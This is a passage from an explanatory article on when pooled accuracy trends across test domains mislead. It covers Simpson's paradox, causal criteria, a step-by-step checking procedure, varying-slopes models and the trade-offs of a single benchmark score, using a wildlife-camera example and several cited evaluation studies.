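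The pooled line can mislead when the mixture in use differs from the mixture in the test set. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied a test in which an AI judge reads the log of an agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. Researchers had deliberately injected 108 of the 163 failures, and the other 55 occurred naturally. Probe, a small trained classifier, located 77.8% of the injected failures and 30.9% of the natural ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model not trained on this task, located 63.9% and 54.5%. Probe led overall, 62.0% to 60.7%, because 66.3% of the test failures were injected. It would fall behind if that share dropped below 63.0%. A developer debugging real runs will mostly see natural failures, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is much better at locating those.

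The pooled line is also a poor summary if users can choose a different model for each domain. The wildlife agency could use the 90% model in the meadow and at the riverbank and keep the 70% model in the forest. Its overall accuracy would be 81.6%, compared with 80.4% if it used the 90% model everywhere. If 70% of the photos came from the forest, choosing a model for each domain would give 69.2%, compared with 63.4% for the better single model.

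Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, explain when knowing the subgroup would help an ideal model. It adds nothing if the same input has the same chance of each label in every subgroup. Otherwise, it should improve the predictions. A clear photo of a bobcat shows a bobcat at any site, so an ideal classifier wouldn't need to know where the camera was. Separate choices help the agency because neither of its models is ideal.

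Finally, some errors may do more harm than others. Per 1,000 photos, the 90% model gets 174 more right outside the forest and 12 fewer right in it. If a mistake in the forest did more than 174 / 12 = 14.5 times as much harm as one elsewhere, perhaps because a protected species lives there, the 70% model would be the better choice. The agency can account for this by multiplying each domain's share by the harm of a mistake there and recomputing the slope.

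Some users care most about accuracy in the weakest domain, which no fixed set of domain weights captures. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares fake-news detectors on Chinese posts about subjects such as health, politics and science. Two detectors have nearly the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but in their weakest domains they score 86.96% and 89.66%. The second detector is the paper's own method.

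### Why the numbers alone can't decide

Pearl argues that the data in a case of Simpson's paradox can't show whether to act on the combined or the separate figures, because the answer depends on what caused what. In the earlier drug example, where the drug looks harmful for each sex but helpful overall, sex influenced who took the drug, and the drug couldn't change anyone's sex, so the separate figures are the right ones to use.

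The same numbers could describe patients with low blood pressure after treatment instead of men, and patients with high blood pressure instead of women. Treated patients would then have low blood pressure more often than untreated ones. If the drug caused this difference, it helped patients partly by lowering their blood pressure, and comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would leave out that benefit. If nothing else influenced who took the drug, the combined figures are the right guide in this case, and they favour the drug.

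Pearl's back-door criterion supports splitting by a single variable if the treatment doesn't affect that variable and splitting by it blocks every path through which some other cause could link treatment and outcome. Knowing which event came first isn't enough to apply the criterion, because splitting by a variable that the treatment doesn't affect can create a false link, and in some causal structures neither the combined nor the separate figures are right.

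For an accuracy trend, the treatment is the choice of model and the outcome is a correct answer. Every model is tested on every photo, so the site doesn't affect which model sees a photo, and the model doesn't change the site. Both sets of figures are therefore correct. The pooled difference is the effect of switching models on an average photo from the test set, and the forest difference is the effect on an average forest photo, so which one to use depends on the decision being made.

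This changes if researchers tested the models on different mixtures of sites. The site then influences which model is tested on a photo, so they should compare the models site by site or use the same site weights for both. If they instead split photos by a model's own confidence, the pooled figure is the right one, because confidence is an effect of the model.

Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing also limits what a slope means. A slope of 0.81 describes how OOD accuracy varies with ID accuracy across existing models. If a developer raises one model's ID accuracy with a method that makes the model rely more on daylight, its OOD accuracy may not follow the line.

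### A checking procedure

Researchers can check a pooled trend in five steps if they have each model's answer to each test example and each example's domain label.

1. Hold the models, the test examples and the score fixed. Every model should answer every example, and the same models should appear in every fit. The score matters too. Xu and Gao found that a rule blaming every agent in a conversation nearly tied with GPT-4.1 on micro-F1, which gives partial credit (49.2% against 50.0%). When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.
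2. Fit one line per domain and estimate how uncertain each slope is, for instance by repeatedly drawing new samples of examples from the domain and refitting.
3. Compute the sign-change weight of each falling domain, and compare it with the mixtures that could plausibly occur in use.
4. Refit the pooled line with each domain left out in turn. A large change means that the result depends on that domain.
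5. Refit with the weights of the intended use. On plain axes this only requires averaging the domain slopes with the new weights. On probit axes, average the accuracies instead.

The last three steps need no new labels or model runs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses task-dependent weights to combine a language model's reliability in subdomains into its reliability in a domain.

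In the camera example, only the forest has a falling line. Its sign-change weight is 62% if meadow and riverbank photos stay in a 2 to 1 ratio. Without that assumption, it lies between 57% (if all the other photos come from the riverbank) and 64% (if they all come from the meadow). An agency that expects between 5% and 40% forest photos can therefore tell that the pooled line rises without knowing its exact mixture.

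| Mixture | Meadow | Riverbank | Forest | Pooled slope | Change from the 70% to the 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.81 | +16.2 points |
| Forest left out | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.97 | +19.3 points |
| Riverbank left out | 86% | 0% | 14% | 0.81 | +16.3 points |
| Meadow left out | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.45 | +9.0 points |
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.42 | +8.3 points |
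| Mostly forest | 20% | 10% | 70% | −0.13 | −2.6 points |

The original slope depends most on the meadow. Leaving out the meadow nearly halves the slope, while leaving out the riverbank hardly changes it. Weighting the domains equally has a similar effect to leaving out the meadow, because it reduces the meadow's share and more than triples the forest's.

The result for the mostly-forest reserve is less certain than it looks in the table. The test set has only 100 forest photos, of which the 70% model gets 63 right and the 90% model 51. The standard error of this 12-point fall is about 3 points if the 90% model gets right only photos that the 70% model also gets right, and about 7 points if their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance. With a forest weight of 70%, this adds 2 to 5 points of standard error to the pooled difference, so a fall of 2.6 points can't be distinguished from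 no change. Plotting more models wouldn't help much, because they would all be tested on the same 100 photos. The reserve needs more labelled forest photos to choose between the models, and until then it has little reason to prefer the one with higher ID accuracy.

### A model with varying slopes

Fitting each domain separately ignores what the other domains suggest about a likely slope, while a single line for all of them ignores their differences. A varying-slopes model is a compromise. For a model with ID accuracy x, its accuracy in domain k is

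y = a_k + b_k x + error

where a_k and b_k are the domain's intercept and slope. The slopes come from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ (tau). β is the slope of a typical domain and τ measures how much domains differ. As Benjamin Vincent (2024), in the tutorial *Simpson's paradox*, explains, shrinking the spread towards zero leads to a single shared line, while letting it grow without limit leads to separate fits.

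In between, the model draws each domain's slope towards β, and it does so more strongly for domains with less data. This is partial pooling. If a domain's own fitted slope has standard error s, the estimate becomes approximately

λ × (fitted slope) + (1 − λ) × β,  with λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Suppose β is 0.8 and τ is 0.3, and two camera sites both have a fitted slope of −0.2. One has many photos and a standard error of 0.1, so λ is 0.9 and its estimated slope is −0.10. The other has few photos and a standard error of 0.6, so λ is 0.2 and its estimated slope is +0.60. The second estimate is positive because the model attributes most of that site's fitted decline to noise.

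*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) shows the value of this with accuracies instead of slopes. It compares two models on three tasks, one of which has few questions and is therefore noisy. Averaging the three accuracies equally gives the noisy task a third of the weight, and the 95% interval for the difference between the models runs from −0.059 to 0.0097. The interval includes zero even though the models really do differ. A hierarchical model reduces the effect of the small task's noise.

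Partial pooling can also hide a real decline. If the second site's slope really is −0.2, the estimate of +0.60 is badly wrong because the site is small. This is the masking problem again, so researchers should publish the separate fits and their uncertainties next to the partially pooled ones.

β also isn't the pooled slope, which gives larger domains more weight. When τ is large compared with the standard errors, β is close to the plain average of the domain slopes, because each domain then counts as one draw from the distribution. In the camera example, β would be about 0.42 and the pooled slope is 0.81.

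Someone planning to use a classifier at a new site might use β to forecast the slope there. How well this works depends on τ. The next table assumes that β is 0.8 and that β and τ are known exactly.

| τ | Range containing 95% of domain slopes | Domains with a falling line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 to 1.19 | Almost none |
| 0.4 | 0.02 to 1.58 | 2% |
| 0.8 | −0.77 to 2.37 | 16% |
| 1.6 | −2.34 to 3.94 | 31% |

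A new domain will almost certainly have a rising line when τ is 0.2, but about one in six will have a falling line when τ is 0.8, which makes β a poor basis for choosing a model in a new domain.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, estimated such a spread of slopes for more than 4,000 language models on six benchmarks. Their horizontal axis was model size rather than ID accuracy, and they let the slope vary with the benchmark, the model's architecture, its contributor and how its developers had adapted it. The square of the average slope was only 1.12 times the total variance in slope across these factors, and they concluded that an average scaling law would be misleading. The average slope is therefore about 1.06 standard deviations above zero. If the slopes are normally distributed, about one context in seven would have a negative slope.

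Estimating τ takes many domains. The three camera slopes have a standard deviation of 0.89, but with so few slopes the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 0.5 to 5.6, even if they have no measurement error. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) avoids a similar problem with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, by treating the exam's four subject domains as fixed instead of estimating a distribution from four values. Its results therefore describe only those four domains and can't be used to forecast a fifth.

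Even a good forecast of the slope doesn't show whether a particular model will lie above or below the line. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained language models to judge how two sentences relate and tested them on seven other data sets during training. For each test set, they calculated how far accuracy was above or below the level expected from ID accuracy. For the same two test sets, these differences rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others, so doing better than expected on one shift did not reliably predict doing so on another. The study covers one kind of task and models trained on at most 128 examples.

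### Missing labels and chance findings

The procedure depends on domain labels, which many test sets lack. Even when labels exist, they may not match the groups in which models behave differently. *AI Cartography* found that some flexible statistical models still fitted the answers well when questions were randomly reassigned to benchmarks, so benchmark names only partly explain which questions go together.

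Splitting results by one label can also pick up the effect of another variable. In Xu and Gao's test, a classifier that reads only the words of the current step was 45.7 points more accurate on injected failures than on natural ones. But every failure in a coding task was injected, while most failures in agentic tasks (where the AI acts step by step) were natural. Among the 68 agentic failures alone, the gap was 12.5 points, too uncertain to rule out zero. The original split therefore mixes the effect of injection with the effect of task type.

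Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighted evaluation for this kind of problem. If the forest has a larger share of night photos than the meadow, researchers can weight the forest photos to match the meadow's share and fit the line again. If the line stops falling, that would suggest darkness is the problem, and researchers would also need to check the meadow's night photos. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that if the data don't represent the people or places of interest, separate figures can be as misleading as combined ones.

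Searching through many groups can also turn up falling trends by chance. Suppose accuracy is truly flat in 20 groups and a researcher runs an independent test on each for a significant slope at the usual 5% level. The chance that at least one group has a significant falling line is 40%, and with 50 groups it is 72%. Alipourfard and colleagues searched 110 pairs of variables from a question-and-answer website and flagged seven as paradoxes. Their search covers only recorded variables, and its result depends on how it divides continuous variables into groups, because small groups have too little data and large ones may still mix different kinds of behaviour.

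Researchers can limit chance findings by naming the groups before looking at the results, or by using a stricter threshold when they test many groups. They can also confirm a finding on new examples. This works for a group such as "photos taken at night", because they can collect new night photos. It doesn't work for lists of individual examples like those OODSelect produces, unless someone first finds a description that would pick out similar examples.

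### The case for a single figure

A pooled figure is more stable than its parts. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 30,000 runs by AI agents on nine benchmarks and measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. For ranking models across diverse tasks, it projects a reliability of 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 if the same number is spread over nine. Each benchmark favours some models, and these advantages partly cancel in a pool.

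This result is about general ability. Hardy and colleagues treat a model's special advantage on one benchmark as noise because they don't assume that it carries over to others. A company that wants an agent only for customer service should care about that advantage, but the pooled ranking averages most of it away, so the ranking can be less useful to that company even when it measures general ability more reliably.

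A single figure also makes results easier to compare, provided that everyone uses the same test set and weights. With 12 benchmarks there are 4,095 possible selections, and a developer could publish the average over whichever one puts its model ahead. Fixing the weights in advance prevents this, although whoever sets them still influences the ranking.

A benchmark's maintainers can keep these advantages by publishing one headline score with fixed weights, along with the number of examples in each domain and each model's accuracy on it. Readers can then compare models on the headline score or reweight the domains to match their own mixture.
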